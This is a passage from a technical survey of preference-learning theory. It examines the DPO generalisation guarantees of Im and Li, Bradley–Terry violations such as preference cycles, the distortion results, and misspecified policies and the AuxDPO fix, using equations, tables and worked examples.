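### Tight clusters and what they guarantee

Im and Li control the brackets by assuming that prompts fall into clusters. Each of K concepts, such as a personality trait or political view, has one cluster of prompts that fit it and one of prompts that conflict with it. The cluster centres for concept k are u + c_k and u − c_k, where u is a vector common to all prompts and the c_k are unit vectors orthogonal to u and to each other. Each prompt's embedding is its cluster centre plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation v in each of d dimensions. All prompts in a cluster have the same preferred and rejected tokens, and no two concepts use the same pair of tokens. The training set contains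 Q prompts from each cluster, so N = 2KQ.

If u has length 1/2, the influences between pairs at the cluster centres are as follows.

| Training pair comes from | Response bracket | Prompt bracket | Influence on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same cluster | 2 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| The opposite cluster of the same concept | −2 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| Another concept with one token in common | 1 or −1 | 0.25 | 0.25 or −0.25 |
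| Another concept with no token in common | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Examples that conflict with a concept help the model learn the examples that fit it, because both brackets change sign. Concepts interfere with each other only through the common vector u, and only when they share tokens. The theorem therefore requires Z, the number of times a token recurs across the responses, to be at most 1/(4‖u‖²). It also requires ‖u‖ to be between 1/4 and 1/2, d to be at most 5Q, and v to be at most 1/(4√Q).

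The proof follows training until the first margin could reach log 3, or about 1.10. Up to that point every weight lies between 1/4 and 1/2, because σ(−log 3) = 1/4. A pair's own concept then contributes at least Q to the sum in the margin equation, while noise and other concepts subtract at most 3Q/8, so every training margin grows. With time scaled so that t is the learning rate times the number of steps, each margin satisfies

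β²t/(8K) ≤ m ≤ 5β²t/K, until t = K·log 3/(5β²).

At the end of this period, all training margins lie between 0.027 and 1.10. The period grows in proportion to K because each concept receives only 1/K of the averaged gradient. The number of samples per cluster cancels out, so collecting more samples per cluster does not shorten training, contrary to a remark in the 2024 version.

The same argument works for a new prompt from one of the clusters if its inner products with the training embeddings stay close to their expected values. The share of new pairs with a margin of zero or less is then at most

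2KQ² · exp(−Q/45).

The exponential comes from the Gaussian tails, and the factor in front comes from adding up the probabilities of all the ways an inner product could deviate too far.

For a fixed error, the exponent must grow with the logarithm of that factor, so the number of samples per cluster grows roughly as log K. Keeping the bound at 5% takes about 880 samples per cluster for 10 concepts, 990 for 100 and 1,110 for 1,000. The total number of training pairs grows faster, from about 18,000 to 2.2 million over the same range, because each new concept needs its own samples.

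The error in Im and Li's model is negligible. They present the bound as demonstrating how hard it is to learn many values at once, but an upper bound can rise with K without the error rising. For one concept with many samples, the first step moves a new margin in the wrong direction only if the noise along c_k is below −1. At Q = 875, that threshold is at least 118 standard deviations from the mean, so the figure of 880 samples comes from the method of proof rather than the difficulty of the task.

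### How many samples the theorem needs

With K = 10 and Q = 875, the error bound comes to 0.055. But the theorem holds only with some probability over the draw of the training set, and that probability has its own formula. In the 2024 version it is at least

1 − 8KQ^(9/4) · exp( −min( c√Q/5, Q^(3/4)/256 ) ),

where c is an unspecified constant. For K = 10 and Q = 875, the subtracted term is over 100 million, so the theorem promises nothing. The term falls below 1 only at about 160,000 samples per cluster, or later if c is small. That version also had a weaker error bound, with Q^(1/4)/6 in the exponent instead of Q/45, which falls below 1 only at about 7 billion samples per cluster.

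The appendix of the 2025 revision has a sharper statement. It introduces a tolerance ε for the noise, which can be at most 1/(16v(Z+2)), and gives

chance of failure ≤ (8Z+4)·KQ² · [ exp(−ε²/16) + exp( −(cε/v)·min(1, ε/(dv)) ) ],

error ≤ 2KQ² · exp( −ε² / (2(2 + dv² + εv)) ).

Im and Li get the simpler theorem by setting v to 1/(32√Q), an eighth of the largest spread the theorem allows. With Z = 4, the exponent of the error bound is then about Q/36, so the published Q/45 is slightly looser than necessary. The next table gives the smallest Q at which the chance of failure falls below 1 for 10 concepts, assuming c is not very small.

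| Noise in each dimension (v) | Token overlap (Z) | Samples needed per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(32√Q) | 1 | 640 |
| 1/(32√Q) | 4 | 3,200 |
| 1/(4√Q) | 1 | 62,000 |
| 1/(4√Q) | 4 | 290,000 |

The example with 875 samples therefore works if the clusters are very tight and tokens hardly recur, in which case the chance of failure is about 0.3%. It does not work at Z = 4. At the largest spread the theorem allows, the number of samples required is again in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

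A deeper problem is that v depends on Q in every row, so the theorem requires tighter clusters as the training set grows. But collecting more data doesn't reduce the spread of a model's embeddings. If v stays fixed, so does the largest permitted ε, and both bounds get worse in proportion to Q². The apparent benefit of more samples therefore comes entirely from the assumption about spread.

### What a small margin can change

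The theorem guarantees positive margins, but a pair with a positive margin can still be ranked in the wrong order.

A margin of log 3 means that the probability ratio of y⁺ to y⁻ has grown by a factor of 3^(1/β), the largest change for any training pair during the period the theorem covers. If the reference policy favours the rejected token y⁻ by more than that factor, y⁻ is still more probable than y⁺ at the end of the period. At the other extreme, a margin of (log 3)/40 means the ratio has grown by a factor of only 3^(1/(40β)).

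| β | Guaranteed growth in the ratio | Largest possible growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.03 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 59,049 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

At β = 0.1, the theorem thus guarantees a correct ranking only for training pairs where the reference policy gives the rejected response less than 1.3 times the probability of the preferred one. The guaranteed drop in loss is also small, from 0.693 to 0.680 for a pair with a margin of 0.027.

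### Checks on trained models

Im and Li tested the predictions by training models on different numbers of personas, with β = 0.01 and 90% of the statements used for training. In addition to output-layer training, which matches the theory, they fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B. As K increased, its loss fell more slowly and its accuracy rose more slowly, on both training and test statements. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-8B-Base in full, with these final results:

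| Personas | Mistral: test error | Mistral: training margin | Qwen: test error | Qwen: training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

Test error rose with every increase in K, and margins fell. The trend is consistent across models and also appears when the hidden layers are trained, which the theory doesn't cover. However, Im and Li drew a different set of personas for each value of K. The single persona in the first row, about rule utilitarianism, doesn't appear in any of the larger sets, so some of the rise in error could come from harder personas.

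The size of the slowdown is harder to compare with the theory. If all runs had the same number of steps, margins should be about eight times smaller with eight personas than with one. If each run was a single pass through its data, runs with more personas had proportionally more steps, so the final margins should be about equal. The observed falls, 13% for Mistral and 64% for Qwen, lie between these predictions. The theorem's upper and lower limits differ by a factor of 40, so almost any of these results could fall within them.

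Its numerical conditions do not fit the experiments. All these models have embeddings with 4,096 dimensions.

| Quantity | What the theorem needs | What the experiments had |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per cluster | At least 820 | 450 |
| Response tokens | A different pair for each concept | "Yes" and "No" for every persona |
| Cosine similarity of prompts from different concepts | At most about 0.2 | High, in Llama-2-7B |
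| Cosine similarity of concept directions | At most about 0.003 | Close to 0 on average |
| Total variance of a cluster | 0.005 for the simplified theorem | At least 0.31 |
| Largest training margin | 1.10 | Average of 1.7 to 2.0 for Mistral |

The appendix extends both theorems to concept directions that are only approximately at right angles, but the tolerance is very small. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016, which is five times the limit.

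Im and Li measured the variance, the average squared distance from the cluster mean, as 0.227 for embeddings scaled to an average length of 1. On the theorem's scale, where each c_k has length 1, the variance is at least 0.31. With that variance, 450 samples per cluster and Z = 1, the bound on the probability of failure is over a million even for a single concept.

The theorem's model also cannot explain the errors in the experiments. If the prompts formed clusters as tight as the model assumes, test error would be close to zero for every K, but Qwen got 18% of comparisons wrong with eight personas. The theory correctly predicts that margins grow more slowly when a dataset covers more concepts, but the errors probably come from overlap between the clusters, which the theory assumes does not occur.

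### Why longer responses have no guarantee

Im and Li also derive an equation for responses of several tokens. A push towards one token changes the log-probability of another in proportion to

α · (h·h′),

where h and h′ are the embeddings of the two contexts, and α is the coefficient from Razin and colleagues' analysis of likelihood displacement, which depends on the model's predictions in both contexts.

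The model's predictions cancel out of the margin equation for single-token responses, but not for longer responses once their prefixes differ. The rate of change of a margin then depends on the model's predictions at every position, and the margins alone don't determine how those predictions change during training. The margin equations therefore no longer form a closed system, and keeping the weights σ(−m_i) between 1/4 and 1/2 is not enough to bound the margins.

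In the single-token model, training on one pair always helps with another that has the same preferred and rejected tokens if their prompt embeddings have a positive inner product. With longer responses, the effect of one token on another can switch from positive to negative as the predictions change, even if the embeddings stay fixed. Im and Li expect well-separated contexts to help here too, but they prove no error bound for responses longer than one token.

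## Preferences that no single score can represent

Im and Li's guarantees cover labels that never conflict. Real raters disagree, and sometimes no set of scores can reproduce how often they prefer one response to another. In that case, DPO's loss stays above the lowest value that a predictor could reach if it were free to assign any probability to each pair, and neither more data nor a larger model closes the gap.

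### The constraint on every triple

DPO predicts the log-odds of a comparison from the difference between two implicit rewards. For any three responses a, b and c to the same prompt, the differences cancel:

[r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] + [r(c) − r(a)] = 0.

DPO scores each response individually and predicts the log-odds of a preference from the difference between two scores, so its log-odds for "a beats b", "b beats c" and "c beats a" always sum to zero. The same constraint applies to separate reward models under Bradley–Terry and to IPO's margins, since IPO changes the loss but still scores responses one at a time.

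If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, all three log-odds are positive and no scores can match them. Scores can also fail to fit when the ranking is consistent. Suppose a beats b 75% of the time and b beats c 75% of the time. Each win rate has log-odds of log 3, so Bradley–Terry requires log-odds of 2·log 3 for a against c, which is a win rate of 90%. If the actual rate is 80%, no scores fit all three comparisons.

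Wills and colleagues measure the size of the violation. Let f(y,y′) be the true log-odds that y beats y′, and draw three responses independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. Their triangle-curl is

I = E[ ( f(y₁,y₂) + f(y₂,y₃) + f(y₃,y₁) )² ].

They prove that I is zero exactly when the preferences follow Bradley–Terry. The cancellation above shows that I is zero under Bradley–Terry. For the converse, let s*(y) be the average log-odds of y against a randomly drawn response. If the sum is zero for every triple, then f(y,y′) = f(y,u) − f(y′,u) for any third response u. Averaging over u gives f(y,y′) = s*(y) − s*(y′), which is the Bradley–Terry form with score s*.

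When I is not zero, the score differences under s* still match the true log-odds with the smallest mean squared error that any scores can achieve, which is I/3. The logistic loss has a curvature of at most 1/4, so a mean squared error of e raises the expected loss by at most e/8. A model that can express s* therefore has a minimum excess loss of at most I/24. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) splits the log-odds in the same way and finds that, to first order, a Bradley–Terry fit keeps only the part that scores can express.

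If all true and predicted win probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss also has a lower bound of δ²·I/6, however large the model is.

### A cycle in numbers

Suppose three equally likely responses form a cycle, in which each beats the next 75% of the time and the third beats the first equally often. The log-odds around the cycle sum to 3·log 3, or about 3.30. The definition of I allows repeated draws, so only 2/9 of triples contain three different responses. Triples with a repeated response contribute zero, so I = (2/9)·(3·log 3)² ≈ 2.41.

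By symmetry, the loss is lowest when all the scores are equal, so the DPO optimum on this prompt is the reference policy, even with unlimited data.

| Excess loss | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower bound, with δ close to 0.25 | 0.025 |
| True minimum | 0.087 |
| Upper bound, I/24 | 0.101 |

The upper bound is fairly tight here, but the lower bound depends heavily on the range allowed for the model's scores. If scores can lie between −5 and 5, δ must be below 0.00005, and the lower bound falls below one billionth while the true minimum stays at 0.087. The proof also replaces δ(1 − δ) with the smaller δ². Keeping the original factor would raise the first figure in the table from 0.025 to 0.075.

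The effect on margin accuracy is different, because accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score. Counting half credit for ties and for a response drawn against itself:

| Predictor | Margin accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal scores, which minimise the DPO loss | 0.50 |
| Any strict ranking that follows two of the three preferences | 0.556 |
| Best predictor that can treat each pair separately | 0.667 |

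Minimising the loss therefore doesn't even give the best accuracy a scoring model can achieve. The calibration inequality, which uses the square root of the excess loss to bound the gap in accuracy, guarantees only that accuracy is within 0.42 of the best. The actual gap is 0.167.

Some violations do not reduce accuracy. In the earlier example with win rates of 75%, 75% and 80%, I/24 is about 0.006, but the best-fitting scores still order all three pairs correctly.

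### The finite-sample bound

Wills and colleagues combine these results into a guarantee for a model trained on n comparisons. They consider networks with ReLU activations, a standard type of neural network, whose scores are clipped to lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − α, the excess loss is at most

C·(L₀N₀)^(−4h/d) + I/24 + 8R + 2M·√( log(2/α) / (2n) ).

The first term is the approximation error. L₀ and N₀ control the depth and width of the network, d is the number of coordinates that describe a prompt and response, and h, which is at most 1, measures how smooth s* is. The second term is the structural error, which comes from the preferences themselves and is the only term that neither network size nor sample size affects. The last two terms are estimation error. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of scores can fit random labels on n examples,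 and M = log(1 + e^(2B)).

The guarantee is weak at realistic sizes. With B = 1, 60,000 comparisons and 95% confidence, the last term alone is 0.024, so margin accuracy could still be 22 percentage points below the best. Reducing that gap to 2 points would take more than 800 million comparisons. The approximation term shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. With d = 4,096, the width of the embeddings in Im and Li's experiments, halving this term requires L₀N₀ to grow by a factor of 2^1024, even if s* is as smooth as the theorem allows.

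The theorem also assumes that training finds the clipped network with the lowest loss on the training data. It still applies to a network with slightly higher loss if the excess loss is added to the bound, but the analysis doesn't limit that excess for a run that stops after one epoch. The analysis also leaves out the path that training takes. The theorem doesn't cover unanimous preferences, because their log-odds are infinite, or the quality of generated text.

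### What the fit recovers instead

If no scores reproduce the preferences, the result depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a weighted average of the KL divergence between true and predicted win probabilities. Each pair's weight is proportional to how often it appears in the data. When Bradley–Terry holds, one set of scores makes every divergence zero, so the weights don't affect the optimum. Otherwise, a closer fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, and the weights determine the balance.

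In the 75% cycle, suppose the dataset has ten times as many comparisons of a with b as of either other pair. The fitted scores then predict that a beats b 71% of the time, close to the true 75%. They also predict that b beats c, and that c beats a, only 39% of the time, although both true rates are 75%. Because the fit reverses two of the three preferences, its accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of each pair would be 42%, worse than guessing.

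Pukdee and colleagues checked the theory with a small neural network and 16 possible responses. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that followed Bradley–Terry and one that did not. As the training set grew from 128 to 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores approached the best-fitting scores in both cases. The average error in the predicted win probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when Bradley–Terry held, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 when it did not.

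Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of collecting data that guarantees Bradley–Terry preferences. If, for each prompt, one source supplies y⁺ and another independently supplies y⁻, the win rates follow Bradley–Terry with the score log(p⁺(y)/p⁻(y)), where p⁺ and p⁻ are the sources' probabilities of producing y. They treat strong dependence between the two responses as a warning sign, for example when someone writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

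Dependence does not prove a violation, however. If every response appears in only one pair, the data contain no triples, and for any win rates strictly between 0 and 1 there are scores that match them. Such data cannot be used to test Bradley–Terry's predictions for comparisons that nobody has collected.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) works through a textbook case in which one rater ranks three responses a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. By two votes to one, the raters prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

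Pooled preferences can also violate Bradley–Terry without forming a cycle. Suppose half of all raters give a, b and c the scores 2, 0 and 0, while the other half give them 0, 0 and −2. Each group follows Bradley–Terry exactly. Together, they prefer a to b 69% of the time and b to c equally often. Bradley–Terry then predicts that they prefer a to c 83% of the time, but they actually do so 88% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the general point that a family of models can fit every individual but not the population.

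In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how the model's internal representation of responses affects this problem. They split the excess loss exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that the model can distinguish but no scores can reconcile. A richer representation lowers the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because it exposes more cycles. They state that the same split holds for DPO. In tests on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the two parts moved in these directions for both reward models and DPO.

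Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can be too rich, and in their experiments the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. The theory doesn't support this conclusion for the best achievable loss. They assume that a richer representation keeps every distinction a coarser one makes, so it can represent any reward the coarser one can, and the lowest possible total cannot rise as the representation gets richer. In their own example, a cycle with win rates of two-thirds, the excess loss is 0.038 with either representation. It is all embedding loss with the coarse representation and all agreement cost with the full one. The rise in total loss at larger sizes in the experiments may instead reflect incomplete fitting.

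### When the average hides strong preferences

A perfect Bradley–Terry fit can still serve people badly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) assume that each user values each response between 0 and 1 and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(k·(u(y) − u(y′))), where u is that user's valuation and k measures how reliably the user's choices follow u. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio, over all populations of users, between the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve and the average value the trained policy achieves.

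In their basic construction with k = 5, 20% of users value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. Averaged over users, a is worth 0.20 and every other response 0.08. But a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because strong and weak preferences each count as a single vote and σ flattens out for large differences. The other comparisons are also even, so equal scores fit the data perfectly, triangle-curl is zero, and DPO stays at the reference policy. If that policy rarely produces a, users get about 40% of the value they could have had.

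No method can avoid this when each user supplies only one comparison. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion is then at least

(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

when there are many possible responses. At k = 5, this is 2.53. For RLHF, and for DPO, which is equivalent to it in their setting, distortion without a KL limit is at most the square of this expression, or 6.4.

A limit on KL divergence makes the worst case much worse, because a policy may have to choose between responses that the data rarely compare. Suppose 97% of users value responses a, b and c at 0.2, 0 and 1, while 3% value b at 1 and the others at 0. Users would choose a over b 71% of the time, and a's average value is more than six times b's. But b wins 3.6% of comparisons against c, while a wins only 3.2%, because the small group strongly prefers b. If the dataset samples c 150 times as often as a or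 b, comparisons with c mostly determine the fitted scores, and b scores higher than a. If the reference policy almost never produces c, the KL limit then leaves the trained policy to choose b over a.

In such constructions, the distortion of RLHF and DPO grows exponentially with k, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a pair can be sampled in a correlated way. The exponential result relies on a large mismatch between the data and the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether distortion can still grow exponentially when the two match.

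Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative that does not use scores, looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. Its distortion never exceeds 2.53 at k = 5, whatever the reference policy, KL limit or sampling of pairs. This is the best possible worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't show that Nash learning produces better responses for typical users.

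### How often real preferences break the rule

Direct measurements for human labels on responses to the same prompt are hard to find. The largest related study, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), covers 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two language models. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, perhaps because people judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Votes between different models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive as predicted. Correcting for this barely changed the models' ranking, so the violations mostly affect predicted win rates.

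Those votes span many prompts as well as many people. In a related test with AI judges, near-copies had a weaker effect within a single prompt. The Arena figures therefore probably overstate the problem for DPO, which compares responses to the same prompt. On a smaller set of Arena data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that GPT-4 beat every other selected model but that the models had no complete ordering.

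Preferences can violate the Bradley–Terry model even when they contain no cycles. In a subset of sushi ranking data that *Carrot and Stick* (2024) examined, every triple had a consistent majority order. But Bradley–Terry also requires the best of three items to beat the worst more often than it beats the middle one, and more often than the middle one beats the worst. Only 69% of triples met this condition.

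AI judges, which often supply preference labels, produce cycles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found them in the judgments of GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model. GPT-4-Turbo was generally less consistent when the models it compared were closer in quality, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was even less consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that a model's cycles come from switching between several consistent rankings, much as cycles in pooled votes come from combining voters' different rankings.

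Theoretical results can make preference cycles look more common than they are. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions about raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. That cycle could be a single triple among thousands, which would hardly change the DPO loss.

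Most preference datasets cannot settle the question, because a test needs many votes on all three pairs in a triple. For the two groups of raters described above, separating the violation from zero by two standard errors would take about 480 votes on each pair. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, has four ratings per pair. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), the two experts who rated each pair disagreed half the time. This disagreement makes small samples uninformative, though it is consistent with Bradley–Terry, which predicts disagreement on close pairs.

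Failing to find cycles is also weak evidence that none exist. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by requiring positive evidence of a consistent majority order. Its simulations use 100 to 900 votes per pair. Even a positive result would establish only the order, and Bradley–Terry could still fail, as it does in the sushi data.

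Researchers have therefore tested some remedies on artificial preference cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) adds a cyclic component to a reward model. It builds its test data from UltraFeedback by judging each pair in a triple of responses on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The model learned these cycles, but the experiment doesn't show how often raters would produce them when judging overall quality.

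## Models that cannot express the true reward

Even when preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly, a language model may be unable to produce the scores behind them. Rafailov and colleagues proved that implicit rewards can reproduce any reward gaps if the policy can be any distribution. A real model has a fixed number of parameters and can represent only some distributions. If none of these has the true reward as its implicit reward, the model is misspecified, and DPO can go wrong even with unlimited comparisons and exact minimisation of the loss.

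### A projection weighted by pair counts

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, by Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, works out which policy DPO chooses in that case. As Pukdee and colleagues showed for the Bradley–Terry loss, the expected loss is a constant plus a weighted sum of KL divergences, so DPO minimises

Σ n_ij · KL(p_ij ‖ q_ij),

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, and p_ij and q_ij are the true and predicted probabilities that i wins. This amounts to projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express, with the pair counts as weights. Here a perfect set of scores exists, but the model can't produce it, so it has to fit some pairs at the expense of others.

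### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues show how badly DPO can go wrong when the model cannot express the true reward. Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1, respectively. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives all three equal probability.

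The first response's implicit reward is βθ higher than the third's, and the second's is βθ lower than the third's. The model therefore cannot rank both the first and the second response above the third. Raters prefer the first response to the third 73% of the time. If most of the data consist of this comparison, the best fit has a positive θ, which ranks the second response last even though it is the best of the three.

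The table gives the exact optimum at β = 1 for different datasets. The first column is the number of comparisons between the first and third responses for each comparison of either other pair.

| Data | θ | First response | Second (best) | Third | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| 1 to 1 | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
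| 13 to 1 | 0.50 | 51% | 19% | 31% | 0.88 |
| First and third only | 1.00 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 0.85 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

This is worse than likelihood displacement, because the best response loses probability while an inferior one gains it. More data in the same proportions would not help. Nor would a reference policy with better coverage, since this one already gives each response a third of the probability. IPO and DPO-Positive also moved θ the wrong way on the 10-to-1 data, though only to 0.10.

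A smaller β makes the outcome more extreme because the data determine the product βθ. At β = 0.1, the 10-to-1 dataset gives θ = 4, and the policy puts 98% of the probability on the first response and 0.03% on the best one. RLHF with the true reward and the same one-parameter policy would put nearly all the probability on the best response.

Balanced data do not always prevent the problem. If the reference policy has θ = 2, the three responses start with probabilities of 87%, 2% and 12%. Training on equal numbers of each pair lowers the probability of the first response to 80% and raises that of the third, the worst of the three, to 17%. The average reward falls by 0.03.

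### What RLHF does differently

To compare the two methods for larger models, Gopalan and colleagues assume that β is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference, whose parameters are θ₀. The implicit reward is then approximately linear in the parameters:

r_θ(y) ≈ β · (θ − θ₀)·∇log π_ref(y).

The error in this approximation is of order β·‖θ − θ₀‖². The projection keeps implicit rewards bounded, so θ − θ₀ shrinks like 1/β, and so does the error. In the same regime the RLHF objective is a linear gain in reward minus a quadratic KL cost, and it has its maximum at

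θ_RLHF ≈ θ₀ + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E[ r*(y)·∇log π_ref(y) ].

The expectation is over responses from the reference policy, r* is the true reward, and F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ∇log π_ref multiplied by its transpose. If F has no inverse, a pseudo-inverse takes its place. In reinforcement learning, this update is called a natural policy gradient step.

In the example, the formula gives θ = −0.5/β. At β = 10 this is −0.05, close to the exact RLHF optimum of −0.053. At β = 1 it is −0.5, only half the exact optimum of −1.00. Most DPO runs use a β well below 1, where this local approximation is least reliable.

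The formula weights each response by its probability under the reference policy, whereas DPO weights each pair by its count. These weightings agree if the two responses in every pair are independent samples from the reference policy. If the true reward gaps are also small, σ is nearly linear over the relevant range, and the DPO solution coincides with the RLHF step. In the table, the 1-to-1 data match what a uniform reference policy would produce, and DPO's θ of −0.43 is close to −0.5. With the reference policy at θ = 2, equal counts no longer match the reference policy, and DPO moves in the wrong direction. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that choosing reliable pair frequencies requires knowing the true reward. That seems too pessimistic when reward gaps are small and β is large, because sampling from the reference policy is then enough.

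### AuxDPO

The formula for the RLHF step also suggests a way to repair DPO. Adding an amount δ(y) to the reward of each response leaves the step unchanged as long as

E[ δ(y)·∇log π_ref(y) ] = 0.

AuxDPO gives every response in the dataset its own trainable offset δ, subject to this constraint, and replaces the margin m with m + δ(y⁺) − δ(y⁻). The offsets absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express, and only the policy is kept after training.

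In the three-response example, the constraint forces the first two offsets to be equal and leaves the third free. The offsets then cancel in the comparison of the first response with the second, so that comparison alone sets 2βθ to the true gap of −1. The free third offset lets the model fit the other two pairs. At β = 1, AuxDPO reaches θ = −0.5 regardless of the pair counts, with an average reward of 1.20. This solution is the local approximation to RLHF, so its average reward is still well below RLHF's 1.42.

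Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned three language models and measured ranking accuracy on the benchmarks MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and RewardBench 2, a test for reward models. In one setting they trained on 80% of the benchmark and tested on the rest. In the other they trained on UltraFeedback. The figures are percentage changes in accuracy from the starting model.

| Model and benchmark | DPO, trained on benchmark | AuxDPO, trained on benchmark | DPO, trained on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO, trained on UltraFeedback |
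|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 comparisons, though IPO beat both in one. The gain also appeared in generated answers. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on it with AuxDPO.

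It is less clear that AuxDPO performed better because it corrected misspecification. The UltraFeedback data contain about 340,000 pairs, so at most 680,000 responses, while the largest model has 8 billion parameters. With so many more parameters than responses, the gradients of the responses are probably linearly independent. If so, only zero offsets satisfy the constraint on the training data, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The code for large models avoids this by replacing the constraint with a penalty on each batch and adding a small bonus for large offsets. The method that performed well is therefore quite different from the one in the theorem.

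The penalty seems to matter. On Llama-3.2-1B, weakening it by a factor of 100 cut the improvement on MMLU-Pro from 45.8% to 39.3%, about the same as DPO's. But Gopalan and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by its accuracy on the same benchmarks, which may make AuxDPO look slightly better than it is.

### When the reward model is too small as well

The comparison so far assumes that RLHF has the true reward. If its reward model had the same limits as the policy in the three-response example, RLHF would learn the same wrong reward as DPO and end up with the same policy. Shi and colleagues therefore compare the methods according to what the reward model and the policy can each express. They assume exact optimisation and unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, and score each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty.

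| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy model express π*? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and online DPO may not catch up |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No, and both models can express the same rewards | RLHF and DPO tie, but online DPO can beat both |
| No | No, and one model can express more rewards than the other | Either can win |

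When only the policy is too small, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy it can represent, so DPO can't do better than RLHF. Shi and colleagues prove that DPO can do worse, using an example that reduces to the same one-parameter policy, (e^θ, e^−θ, 1). The true rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Any change in θ improves DPO's fit to one good response and worsens its fit to the other, so DPO stays at the reference policy for every β. At β = 0.1, RLHF moves nearly all the probability to one of the good responses, which raises the score from 0.67 to 0.89.

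In this example the pairs do come from the reference policy, so the pair counts do not cause the gap. At large β, RLHF would stay at the reference policy too. The gap appears only below β = 1/3, when moving a long way from the reference becomes worthwhile, and a local analysis like the one behind AuxDPO cannot detect it.

The result reverses when the reward model is limited instead of the policy. Suppose the policy can be any distribution, but the reward model always gives the third response the average of the other two rewards. The best such model gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF has nothing to optimise and stays at 0.67. DPO reaches π* and scores 0.96.

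When the reward model and the policy cannot express the true reward but can express the same set of rewards, RLHF and DPO minimise the same loss over that set and arrive at the same policy. This extends the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved. If one model can express more than the other, which method does better can even depend on luck. In an example constructed by Shi and colleagues, the reward model can express only a single function, which wrongly rates one of the two good responses below the bad one. This reward still leads RLHF to favour the other good response, and RLHF scores 0.73 against DPO's 0.67. DPO's implicit reward fits the comparisons better here, so a better fit does not guarantee a better policy.

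### Whether online data help

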